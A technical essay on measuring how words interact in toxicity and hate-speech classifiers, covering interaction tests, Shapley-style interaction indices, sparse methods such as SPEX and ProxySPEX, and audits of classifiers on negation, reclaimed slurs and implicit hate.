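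The bound fails when there is synergy. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if a sentence contains both "wife" and "pig", and 0 otherwise. "Wife" occurs in ten sentences, four of which also contain "pig", and "pig" occurs in one more sentence without "wife". Then â is 0.4 for "wife" and 0.8 for "pig", so the second assumption holds. Replacing "wife" lowers the score by 1 in four sentences and has no effect in the other six, so its average effect is 0.4. In general, the average effect of such a word equals p, which can be as high as 1.

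So an average below 0.25 doesn't show that a word is harmless, and one above 0.25 doesn't show that it is harmful by itself.

### Seven classifiers and five group names

Madhavan and Wadhawan tested the method on tweets labelled for offensive language and on reader comments labelled for hate speech. They trained seven classifiers on each dataset: logistic regression, a support vector machine, gradient boosting, naive Bayes and three small neural networks. They then measured the average effects of the words "female", "black", "gay", "hispanic" and "african", using substitutes generated by the masked language model RoBERTa.

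All 70 average effects fall between 0 and 0.217, which is consistent with the bound and shows that replacing these words changed the scores only modestly on average. But none of the scored words is a slur or insult. Most words in any language probably have average effects far below 0.25, so the result would be more informative if known slurs had scored above 0.25, especially slurs that usually appear alongside other abuse.

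The set-up also left little room for interactions. The classifiers received only counts of the words in each text, without their order, and the preparation removed very common words, a category that often includes "not". Logistic regression on word counts is additive except for the final step that turns the sum into a probability. The neural networks and gradient boosting can learn that certain words are worse together, but without word order, none of the seven classifiers could tell who was insulting whom.

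Most average effects are lower than the classifiers' predictions for the same words, but the gradient-boosting results show that this difference means little. On the tweets, the gradient-boosting classifier predicted 0.269 for all five words, which is probably its score for any text containing none of the words it relies on. The average effects were lower, between 0.003 and 0.033, because subtracting one score from another removed a constant that had nothing to do with the groups.

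The neural networks show the opposite pattern. On the tweets, all three predicted 0.000 for each of the five words, yet the average effects reached 0.200 for "african" and 0.170 for "female". Madhavan and Wadhawan suspect that these networks overfitted the data. If the predictions are for each word on its own, an interaction could also explain the gap, because a word that has no effect alone can still raise the score next to certain neighbours. Telling these explanations apart would take more than the published averages. It would require the scores of individual sentences, with the word and its neighbours replaced separately and together.

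## Testing for interactions and measuring them

Testing whether two tokens interact in a sentence requires scores for four versions of it: the original, one with only the first token replaced, one with only the second replaced, and one with both replaced. The invented scores for "Your wife is a pig" cover these four versions. Measuring each token's effect separately already gives the first three scores, so the test takes only one more run of the classifier.

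The "stupid" example from CFL lacks that last run. Madhavan and colleagues replaced the group name and the insult only one at a time, so they never scored a sentence such as "Many people are smart". Combined with the three published scores, a missing score of x gives an interaction of

0.92 − 0.88 − 0.05 + x = x − 0.01.

The missing score is probably low, which would put the interaction close to zero, but the published numbers don't settle it.

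All four versions should use the same fixed replacement words, since sampled ones can add interactions of their own. A fixed classifier normally gives a sentence the same score every time, so a single sentence needs no significance test. But the result depends on the replacement words, so the test is worth repeating with a few different pairs.

It also depends on the rest of the sentence. Take the earlier case of a comment that is toxic whenever it contains at least two of three particular words. With the third word in place, the interaction between the other two is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which looks like redundancy. With the third word replaced, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, which looks like synergy. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, therefore write the test with its context made explicit:

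Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

Here T is the set of other tokens left in place, and v is the score of the partly replaced sentence. When the question is about one comment as written, T should contain all the other tokens.

Testing every pair in a comment of 20 tokens takes 211 scores: one for the original, 20 for the single replacements and 190 for the pairs. A quicker check takes 22 scores, for the original, the single replacements and one version with every token replaced. If the token effects don't add up to the total drop, as in the "wife" example, some tokens interact. Tokens can still interact when the effects do add up, because positive and negative interactions can cancel.

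### Probabilities or log-odds

Suppose a classifier scores comments in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability it outputs. A harmless comment scores −3, and each slur adds 4.

| | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No slur | −3 | 0.047 |
| Either slur alone | 1 | 0.731 |
| Both slurs | 5 | 0.993 |
| Interaction | 0 | −0.42 |

The slurs' effects are strictly additive in the classifier's logit, but in probabilities the slurs look strongly redundant, because the first leaves the second little room to raise the score. When scores are low, additive words can look synergistic instead. If the comment starts at a logit of −6 and each of two mildly rude words adds 2, the probability is 0.002 with neither word, 0.018 with one and 0.119 with both, so the interaction in probability is +0.09.

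Other interactions remain under any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order. Adding "wife" left the score at 0.05 next to "delight" but raised it from 0.10 to 0.80 next to "pig", and no such rescaling can make those two effects equal. The same is true of a word like "not", which raises the score in some contexts and lowers it in others.

Probabilities are the right scale when a decision depends on the size of the score, for example on how much a training penalty will fall. Log-odds are better for testing whether words interact inside a classifier, because many classifiers add up evidence and convert the total into a probability only at the end. The choice of scale doesn't affect which versions of a sentence a filter with a fixed threshold removes. Neither scale measures harm to readers, who may not respond to a second slur as either calculation implies.

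The drawback of log-odds is that they magnify small differences near 0 and 1. A change from 0.98 to 0.99 is about as large in log-odds as one from 0.50 to 0.67. In the "stupid" example, a missing score of 0.02 would give an interaction of about −0.50 in log-odds, and 0.04 would give about +0.22. In probabilities, the same two guesses give 0.01 and 0.03. I would report both scales, since a result that appears on only one of them may reflect the scale more than the words.

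Tsai and colleagues analyse probabilities. When a model chooses among several classes, Sarpong and Commey instead explain the logit, the log-odds-like score that the model produces before converting it to a probability. Interaction scores on the two scales are not comparable.

### How much of a sentence is additive

Pairwise tests don't show how far a whole sentence departs from additivity. A regression does:

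1. Make many copies of the sentence, replacing each token with probability one half.
2. Score every copy.
3. On most of the copies, fit an additive model with a constant and one coefficient per token.
4. Use the model to predict the scores of the remaining copies, and compute R².

R² is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared prediction errors to the sum of squared deviations from the mean score. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than guessing the mean. The next step is to add one coefficient for every pair of tokens and measure how much R² improves on the held-out copies. Held-out copies are needed because a comment of 30 tokens has 435 pairs, and with that many coefficients a model can match the copies it was fitted on without predicting new ones.

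Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on three tasks in *SPEX*. A DistilBERT model judged the sentiment of movie reviews, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered questions about texts from two datasets, HotpotQA and DROP. For sentiment, they analysed the logit for positive sentiment. For question answering, they analysed the log-perplexity of the model's original answer, which is higher when the model assigns that answer a lower probability. They tested each fit on 10,000 new random maskings per text. Blanks in the table mark fits that took too much computation.

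| Task | Length | Single tokens | With pairs | With triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Sentiment | 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Sentiment | 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | |
| Sentiment | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | | |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | |

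For short reviews, adding pair terms to the additive model removed about three quarters of its error, and adding triples reduced it only slightly more. Question answering depended much more on combinations, as expected when the answer requires facts from several sentences.

An additive R² of 0.84 is weaker evidence that interactions are small than it seems. Suppose a sentence scores 1 if it contains both of two words and 0 otherwise. The best additive model gives each word a coefficient of 0.5 and has an R² of 0.67, even though neither word raises the score by itself. The R² is the same if the sentence is toxic with either word, or with one word unless the other negates it.

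The random copies also differ a lot from the original comment. Nearly all random maskings of a 40-word comment keep between 10 and 30 words, so the regression data include almost no copies with only one or two words missing. Much of the text is also broken. Kang and colleagues filled the gaps with a symbol for unknown words. Pham and colleagues found that deleting half the words badly hurts BERT classifiers' performance, which suggests that some of the measured interactions may come from the gaps. Checking the fit separately on copies with one or two natural replacements would show whether it holds near the original.

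Shapley values make a poor additive model of this kind. When used to predict the scores of masked reviews, they had an R² of 0.62 for reviews of 8–15 words and −0.25 for reviews of 32–63 words, which is worse than predicting the mean. They add up to the score of the complete text, but they aren't guaranteed to predict the scores of partially masked versions accurately.

### Interaction indices

Since Δᵢⱼ(T) changes with the context T, a single number for a pair has to be some average over contexts. An interaction index is a rule for taking that average and for scoring single tokens. Under each index, a pair's score is the sum of weight × Δᵢⱼ(T) over every possible T. In the formulas below, n is the number of tokens in the sentence and t is the number in T.

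| Index | Weight on each context | Contexts that count most |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | t!(n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)! | every size of context counts equally |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1 / 2ⁿ⁻² | about half the other tokens present |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2t!(n − t − 1)! / n! | few other tokens present |
| Faith-Shap | 6(t + 1)!(n − t − 1)! / (n + 1)! | middling numbers of tokens present |

(The last two formulas are for analyses that stop at pairs.)

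For a single token, the Shapley interaction index equals the ordinary Shapley value. For a pair, it equals one token's Shapley value when the other token is always present minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. The Banzhaf index instead ensures that when two tokens are merged into one unit, the unit's score is the sum of their scores. With either index, the scores for tokens and pairs do not add up to the total change in the classifier's score.

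*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) defines an index designed to restore that total. It scores each token by its effect when every other token is absent and assigns the rest to pairs, so harm that needs two words together goes only to the pair. For "Your wife is a pig", the index gives 0 to "wife", 0.05 to "pig" and 0.70 to the pair, which add up to the full 0.75. Shapley values divide the same total into 0.35 for "wife" and 0.40 for "pig", which hides that "wife" adds no toxicity by itself.

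Faith-Shap also preserves the total. Tsai and colleagues define it as the best approximation, using only single-token and pair terms, to the scores of all partly replaced sentences. The approximation must exactly match the scores of the original and fully replaced sentences. A variant, Faith-Banzhaf, drops this requirement and weights all versions of the sentence equally, which makes it the same as the pairwise regression above.

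With only two tokens, every index gives the pair the same score. They part ways when a sentence scores 1 only if it contains all three of three words:

| Index | Each word | Each pair | Sum of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2.25 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

The negative scores from Faith-Shap correct for pairs that overlap, much as single-word coefficients do in an ordinary regression with pair terms. They don't mean that the words reduce toxicity.

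Tsai and colleagues give an example in which Shapley-Taylor produces misleading values. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each contributes 1 unit, but every pair loses 0.1 through poor cooperation. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 per person and −0.091 per pair, close to the 1 and −0.1 in the setup. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, because nobody achieves anything alone, and then has to give each pair +0.1 to reach the total, which suggests that the pairs cooperate well. The example is artificial, and Tsai and colleagues were promoting their own index, Faith-Shap. But the weakness is real, because a word's effect when all other words are missing may be a poor guide to its effect in a sentence.

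They also applied Faith-Shap to a BERT model that predicts whether a movie review is positive. In "I have Never forgot this movie", "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, while the pair scored +0.818. In a negative review containing "appalling waste", the pair scored +0.357, meaning that the two words together lowered the predicted probability less than their separate scores would suggest. Because the model outputs probabilities, the second result could come from the scale alone, as with the two slurs. The first is harder to explain that way, because the words' effect changes direction when they appear together.

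### Finding a few large interactions in a long text

Exact interaction indices, like exact Shapley values, require the score of every subset of tokens. Even listing the candidate interactions can take a lot of computation, because a 100-word text contains about 75 million sets of five words.

One shortcut is to measure only interactions between neighbouring pieces of text. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020) estimates the Shapley interaction index this way, assuming that a word or phrase interacts mostly with the text next to it. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues provide some support for this assumption in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (2024), where they found that language models show stronger Shapley-Taylor interactions within idioms. But the assumption would be risky for toxicity, because words like "melanin" and "worth"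 can be harmful together even at opposite ends of a sentence.

SPEX, the method that Kang and colleagues introduced, makes no assumption about distance. It relies on sparsity, meaning that a few interactions account for most of the variation in the score. It searches for them with a Fourier transform, which gives every set of tokens T a coefficient:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| f(S), summed over all S.

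The coefficient for a set of tokens T is the average of the scores of all versions S of the text, with a plus sign if S keeps an even number of tokens from T and a minus sign if it keeps an odd number. For a pair, the Banzhaf interaction is four times this coefficient. Kang and colleagues prefer these coefficients to the interaction terms m(S) because small errors in the scores cause only small errors in the coefficients. An earlier method that searched for the interaction terms directly failed in practice when noise built up.

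SPEX avoids scoring all the versions in three steps. It first chooses masks that sort the coefficients into groups, so the scores give only each group's total. If large coefficients are rare, many groups contain just one large coefficient. It then repeats the measurements with shifted masks. Each shift flips a coefficient's sign or leaves it alone, depending on which tokens are in the coefficient's set, so the pattern of flips identifies the set. The shifts come from an error-correcting code, so SPEX can read the pattern even if noise corrupts part of it. Finally, it subtracts the coefficients it has found, which leaves more groups with just one large coefficient, and continues until it finds no more.

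In the motivating example, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words give positive credit to both "never" and "fails". SPEX assigns the credit to the pair. Hiding "never" alone leaves "Her acting … fails to impress", which the model scores as negative.

SPEX can handle about 1,000 inputs. Kang and colleagues report that it improves faithfulness, measured by R² on new masks, by up to 20% over single-feature methods. R² rose from 0.66 to 0.87 for reviews of 64–127 words, but only from 0.44 to 0.48 for DROP passages of 256–511 words.

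SPEX is unnecessary for most social media comments. At its main setting, it uses 16,128 scores for a text of 8–11 words, although such a text has at most 2,048 versions to score. It needs fewer scores than an exhaustive search only from around 15 words. Even at 32–63 words, where listing all the pairs is still feasible, its lead on sentiment was small (0.93 against 0.90 for pairs), and pairs did slightly better on HotpotQA. SPEX is most clearly useful for long documents and language model prompts.

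Kang and colleagues tried one such prompt, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is already moving away from the five people on the track. GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction combining both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. For a small Llama model, SPEX instead gave negative scores to many words in the prompt's final sentence, an irrelevant remark about not having stretched. Removing that sentence raised accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%, which supports the attribution in this case.

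### When interactions are not sparse

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without sparsity. If several large coefficients fall into the same group, their sign patterns mix and the decoder can't identify which sets they belong to.

Abusive comments may well cause this problem. Suppose any one of ten insults is enough to move the score from 0 to 1. If the score is a probability, all 1,023 combinations of the insults have equally large coefficients. A random mask would remove all ten insults only once in 1,024 tries, so nearly every masked version would get the same score and the search would have almost nothing to learn from. Switching to log-odds helps if the classifier adds up the insults, because the interactions then disappear. Masks that remove more of the text would help too.

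A low R² on new masks means that the list of interactions is incomplete, though the interactions found can still be real. In reviews of more than 1,000 words, SPEX found about 82 coefficients on average and reached an R² of 0.71. The remaining 29% of the variation could come from many small interactions or from large ones that SPEX missed.

### Tree-based successors

*ProxySPEX* (2025), by Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, cuts the number of model runs by a factor of about ten. It relies on a second regularity: when a set of tokens interacts strongly, its subsets tend to as well. On samples of sentiment and image-captioning data, when a set of tokens had one of the largest coefficients, so did more than 80% of the subsets formed by removing one token.

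Decision trees suit this structure because they build combinations one feature at a time. ProxySPEX scores randomly masked copies of the text and trains gradient-boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees, to predict the scores. It then computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees, without running the original model again, and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. Butler and colleagues report explanations roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than those of an additive model.

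Trees can detect harm that needs two words together, because each word still raises the score on average across the masks. They do worse on interactions in which no single word or smaller group of words has an effect on average, as Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations. Negation can produce such an interaction. Suppose "You are really stupid" and "You are not human" are equally toxic, while "You are not stupid" and "You are really human" are harmless and have equal scores. If the test swaps "not" with "really" and "stupid" with "human", neither swap changes the average score, so a tree has no reason to split on either word first, and an additive model would have an R² of zero.

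Two more methods appeared in the first half of 2026. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) estimates how much each contributor's data matters to an image generator. It keeps the whole tree model, on the grounds that discarding small coefficients can hurt accuracy when larger combinations matter. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) replaces the trees with a tensor network, a compact way to represent a function of many inputs, and applies it to graphs.

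The broadest comparison is in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), by Thies, Baniecki and colleagues. Their method, ProxySHAP, calculates the interaction indices of a tree model exactly, and much faster than ProxySPEX does. It can then correct for the trees' mistakes by estimating the interactions in the differences between the real scores and the trees' predictions. Across 54 datasets, it had lower error than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, an earlier regression method.

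The correction can make results worse because its noise grows with the number of inputs n and the size k of the interactions, roughly as nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of masks. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, or when the number of masks is far larger than nᵏ⁻¹. They also found that a plain regression with interaction terms often does about as well as the trees, and sometimes better, as long as there aren't too many terms to fit, which makes it practical for short comments.

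### From movie reviews to toxicity

Neither Kang and colleagues nor Butler and colleagues tested toxicity. Both used movie reviews and the same two question-answering datasets, and Butler and colleagues added image captions. For question answering, both used Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards. The collection Thies and colleagues used covers tables, images, language and graphs, but their most detailed text results concern how an image model matches captions to pictures.

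Sentiment is probably the closest of these tasks to toxicity, and negation complicates both. But a long review usually contains many mild clues, while a single slur can determine a toxicity score. The R² values for abusive comments could therefore be higher or lower than those for reviews, so anyone relying on single-token scores should run the regression on their own classifier and data.

Recent tests on language models also measure the direction of an interaction. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) measures how much one token changes the attribution of another. In a small transformer that adds integers, a minus sign changed the attribution of the number after it by +5.38, while the number changed the minus sign's attribution by −1.95. The same method might show whether "not" acts on "stupid" or the reverse.

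However, such asymmetries come from gradients and other internal signals. When Baniecki and colleagues apply their method to Shapley values, the two directions are equal by construction. The four-version test is also symmetric, so "wife" changes the effect of "pig" by 0.70 and "pig" changes the effect of "wife" by the same amount. An outside auditor who sees only scores can use these measures to learn that two words interact, but not which one acts on the other.

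Large searches also don't solve the problem of unnatural text, because they have to mask many tokens at once. A sensible way to use these methods on toxicity is to search for candidate pairs and then run the four-version test on each, replacing the tokens with ordinary words and leaving the rest of the comment unchanged.

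## How word scores fare on hate speech and toxicity

Word scores can make a harmless sentence look hateful when it contains an alarming word, such as a slur that its targets have reclaimed. They can also miss a hateful sentence in which every word is inoffensive. Classifiers that process whole sentences make both mistakes too, so token effects computed from those classifiers have the same errors.

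### Alarming words in harmless sentences

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short cases across 29 tests, to find out what hate speech classifiers get wrong. They chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, and the other 11 contain harmless sentences made by slightly altering hateful ones. At least four of five annotators agreed with every label, so few of the classifiers' errors are disputes over the label.

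Röttger and colleagues tested two BERT classifiers, trained on different collections of tweets, and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of cases each classifier got right in some of the tests. It leaves out SiftNinja, which recognised only 9% of the hateful cases, so its good results on harmless cases mean little.

| Test | Example | BERT 1 | BERT 2 | Perspective |
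|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful slur | "You are just a [slur] to me." | 60 | 41 | 66 |
| Reclaimed slur | (a speaker's boast about themselves) | 40 | 33 | 28 |
| Hate using negation | "[Group] lives do not matter." | 85 | 61 | 96 |
| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die." | 13 | 12 | 4 |
| Hate quoted to condemn it | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 27 | 33 | 16 |
| Neutral mention of a group | "I live with two [group]." | 21 | 59 | 84 |
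| Harmless swearing | (a complaint about being stuck somewhere) | 99 | 100 | 98 |

Perspective correctly classifies 96% of hateful sentences that use negation, but only 4% of non-hateful sentences that negate hate. A classifier that ignored negation and flagged both kinds would score 100% and 0%, so the 96% is little evidence that Perspective handles negation.

Success on reclaimed slurs depended almost entirely on which slur the sentence contained. The first BERT classifier seems to have learned a label for each slur, since it accepted all 15 reclaimed uses of "bitch" and 17 of 19 of the n-word, but none of the 47 reclaimed uses of three slurs for gay people.

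Swearing was the exception, as the three classifiers almost never flagged harmless swearing but caught between 73% and 100% of the hateful sentences with swear words. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the classifiers can distinguish different uses of profanity. But a table of word scores could also pass this test, because the hateful sentences name a group and the harmless examples don't. The first BERT classifier may well have relied on that difference, since it also flagged 79% of the neutral statements that mention a group.

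A test for interactions will find little in a classifier that ignores context and raises the score by the same amount wherever a slur appears. The slur's token effect barely varies, so an additive model fits well and the average effect carries over to new sentences. The classifier will still be wrong about every reclaimed use. A good additive fit shows that word scores summarise the classifier well, not that harm adds up word by word.

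Real services react to context, but not always helpfully. In their 2025 audit of five services, Hartmann and colleagues replaced terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant ones, using 34 pairs. The swap changed the scores of harmless sentences more than those of hateful ones. Amazon's service had the strongest bias, against terms for Muslims and Jews, but this bias vanished in hateful sentences. The auditors attribute the difference to the upper limit on scores.

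This redundancy distorts averages. In HateXplain, one of the audit's datasets, 85% of the sentences containing the identity terms were hateful. An average over all these sentences mostly reflects cases where the term has the least effect, so it understates the bias against harmless sentences. That could be one reason Madhavan and colleagues found such small average effects for "Muslim", since their sentences also came from collections of toxic and offensive posts.

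Hartmann and colleagues also examined 928 harmless texts that the services had flagged. Neutral sentences with an identity term made up 6% (Perspective) to 27% (Microsoft) of these errors. Replies arguing against hate made up 6% to 9%, and reclaimed language up to 10%. The coders looked at Shapley values for each word when deciding what caused each error, so these percentages aren't an independent check on word scores.

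### Reclaimed slurs in a 2026 audit

As Perspective shuts down, platforms are turning to language models for moderation. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose models and four moderation models on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post, and by majority vote they judged about 59% of the uses to be reclaimed.

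The models agreed poorly with these labels. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and for the n-word it was below zero for nearly every model. Calling every post reclaimed would give an accuracy of 59%. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, both after receiving explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed post.

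The models did best on "bitch" and worst on the n-word. Perspective showed the same contrast in HateCheck six years earlier, when it labeled 73% of the reclaimed uses of "bitch" non-hateful but none of the reclaimed uses of the n-word. Newer systems evidently haven't fixed this problem, although the audit doesn't cover the strongest current models, since GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 all date from 2024.

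The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage in some ways. The annotators had to assume that each post's author belonged to the group in question, but the task definition given to the models didn't include this assumption. WildGuard is designed to judge requests to chatbots, so a standalone post is an unusual input for it.

Adding definitions to the prompt helped some models and hurt others. ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, improved its F1 score on reclaimed uses from 0.45 to 0.64 when its policy included a sentence allowing reclaimed language. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of true cases found.) Chance and Chang attribute the gain to the model giving lower scores overall, not to better discrimination. The average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the model separated the two slightly better, but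 much of the change resembles lowering a word's score regardless of context.

These results don't prove that the slurs caused the errors, because every post contained one and the audit never replaced it. WildGuard might have flagged many of the same posts without their slurs. Replacing each slur with an ordinary form of address would show whether the slurs caused the errors.

### Hateful sentences without alarming words

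Implicit hate speech, which contains no slurs or swear words, is hard to collect because researchers can't search for it by keyword. For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) therefore had the language model GPT-3 write it. They gave the model hateful and harmless example sentences about 13 minority groups and collected 274,186 new statements, about half of them hateful. For about 14,000 of these, they also steered GPT-3 towards wording that a toxicity classifier would misjudge. The sentence linking melanin to a person's worth comes from this dataset.

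Only 1.8% of the statements contain a word from a standard profanity list. Among the statements written to be toxic, no group's share exceeds about 6%, so a filter based on that list would miss nearly all of these toxic statements.

The labels can be wrong because they record what the researchers asked GPT-3 to write. When people checked unsteered output, they agreed with 95% of the harmless labels but only 68% of the toxic labels. The evaluations below use statements that people had rated.

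Hartvigsen and colleagues measured how often a classifier gave a toxic statement a higher score than a harmless one (the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing).

| Test set | HateBERT | HateBERT after training on ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, rated by people | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The Implicit Hate Corpus has 22,584 tweets, and 96.8% of them contain no listed profanity. HateBERT did little better than chance on these tweets, and training on machine-written examples helped only modestly.

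CFL's lookup tables come from tuned versions of HateBERT. If those versions are similarly weak, their scores contain almost no trace of implicit hate, and CFL would need a better classifier before any method of averaging or combining token effects could recover it.

Commercial services had the same weakness in 2024. The five that Hartmann and colleagues audited missed between about a third and three quarters of the hateful statements in ToxiGen. Perspective missed 75% of them, compared with about 21% in each of two datasets of explicit hate. Its AUC on ToxiGen was still 0.83, because it usually scored hateful statements higher than harmless ones, even though most of the hateful statements scored below the threshold of 0.5. Token effects computed from the scores could therefore pick up some implicit hate that the service's yes-or-no classifications miss.

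The auditors also computed Shapley values for the words in missed statements. For three of the five services, "lucky" was among the five words most responsible for the misses, and "health", "brave" and "greatest" also appeared in the lists. These scores identify words that made a hateful statement look harmless but don't locate the hate, which may not be in any single word.

More recent models do better on this type of text. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, tested several on 982 posts, about 40% of them from ToxiGen. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini classified 75% to 78% of all the posts correctly, compared with 50% for Perspective. Accuracy was 20% higher on the machine-written statements than on posts by people. Implicit hate in GPT-3's style may have become relatively easy to classify, which would make ToxiGen a less demanding test than it was in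 2022.

### Removing group names from a classifier

The obvious remedy for classifiers that overreact to group names is to delete the names. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) compares this with a method that keeps the names but limits their influence. The experiment is one of the most direct tests of what happens to words that matter mainly in combination with other words.

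They trained BERT on 24,353 posts from the social network Gab, 2,027 of them hateful. To find words that classifiers were oversensitive to, they trained a logistic regression on word counts and picked 25 identity terms from its highest-weighted words, including "muslim", "black" and "homosexual". They then collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing these terms. They assumed the articles contained no hate speech except in quotations, so they counted every flagged article as a classifier error.

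Their alternative to deletion relies on sampling and occlusion, a method that averages a phrase's effect over sampled nearby words:

1. Keep the phrase and have a language model write new words for the positions around it.
2. Score this text with the phrase in place, then with padding symbols hiding the phrase.
3. Subtract the second score from the first, and average the difference over many samples.

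In symbols, the importance of phrase p is

φ(p) = E[ s(x) − s(x∖p) ],

where x is the sentence with new neighbouring words, x∖p is the same text with the phrase hidden, and s is the classifier's raw score for "hate" minus its raw score for "not hate". Plain occlusion skips the first step, so it gives the token effect in the sentence as written.

During training, Kennedy and colleagues added a penalty to the usual loss L′:

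L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)²,

summed over the group names w in the sentence. The larger α is, the harder the training pushes their importance towards zero.

Averaging over neighbours shrinks the penalty on a word that raises the score only in combination with another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group's name adds 3 to the raw score next to a dehumanising word and nothing elsewhere, and that one in ten sampled contexts contains such a word. In a hateful sentence, plain occlusion gives the name an importance of 3 and a squared penalty of 9. Sampling and occlusion gives it an importance of 0.3 and a penalty of 0.09. If the classifier instead added 3 for the name in every context, both penalties would be 9. Sampling and occlusion therefore discourages the classifier from reacting to the name itself but leaves it mostly free to react to the combination. This applies only to combinations with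 nearby words, because the rest of the sentence stays fixed.

A year later, Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated most of the experiment with the original code. All figures are percentages.

| Method | F1 on Gab | News accuracy | F1 in rerun | News accuracy in rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67.9 | 77.8 | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| Names removed | 63.4 | 89.8 | 57.8 | 84.4 |
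| Plain occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 89.4 | 56.5 | 90.2 |
| Sampling and occlusion, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 64.2 | 74.6 |
| Sampling and occlusion, α = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1 | not run | not run |

In the original experiment, deleting the names cut false alarms on news articles by about half but lowered the share of hateful posts found from 66.8% to 60.1%. The strong penalty on context-averaged importance reduced false alarms just as much but lowered F1 by only about one point. The plain occlusion penalty was barely better than deletion, as one would expect if it also suppresses useful combinations.

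A group name is not hateful by itself, but a classifier must use it to recognise many hateful sentences. A lookup table that sets such names to zero has much the same problem as the classifier that had no access to them, while giving them a high score causes false alarms. An additive score cannot avoid both problems, because the information lies in the interaction between the name and its neighbours. The penalty works by bringing the name's average effect close to zero while its effect in particular contexts can remain large.

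Over ten training runs, F1 varied with a standard deviation of about 3 points for both plain BERT and deletion, so the 1.6-point gain from the weaker penalty could be due to chance. The loss from deleting names is probably real. On a second dataset, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, BERT already classified 92.3% of the news articles correctly, and every BERT variant had an F1 between 53.8 and 55.6.

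The rerun supports parts of the result. F1 scores on Gab were all lower than in the original, but the weaker penalty again had the highest. Purohit and colleagues write that they could not reproduce the claim that the penalty finds more hateful posts than deletion does, but their own figures support it. The weaker penalty found 66.2% of hateful posts and deletion found 56.0%, a slightly wider gap than in the original. However, deletion lowered F1 by only 2.3 points, well within the variation between runs.

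Two other findings count against the penalty. In the rerun on Stormfront, the strong version lowered news accuracy slightly, from 91.9% to 90.9%, whereas Kennedy and colleagues had reported a rise to 95.4%. On a new set of tweets, averaging over neighbours gave no advantage. Sampling and occlusion reached an F1 of 66.4 and plain occlusion 69.1, both far above ordinary BERT at 51.6. The central comparison on Gab, between deletion and the strong penalty, still rests on the original experiment.

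### What people mark as toxic

Another way to examine whether toxicity belongs to particular words is to have people mark what is toxic in a text. For TRuST, a dataset that merges five earlier ones, Atil and colleagues had students label 11,498 posts and mark the toxic part, or span, of the 5,506 they judged toxic. The students could mark individual words or the entire sentence.

The annotators marked the entire sentence in 33% of the toxic posts. Some of these posts may be very short and contain only abuse. In others, the annotators presumably couldn't isolate the words that made the post toxic. The proportion also depends on the mix of sources, which include ToxiGen, so it isn't an estimate for social media in general.

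When the annotators marked specific words, the median span was one word and the mean was 1.9. The longest span was 11 words, so these lengths probably leave out the whole-sentence cases. Agreement between annotators was moderate, at 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

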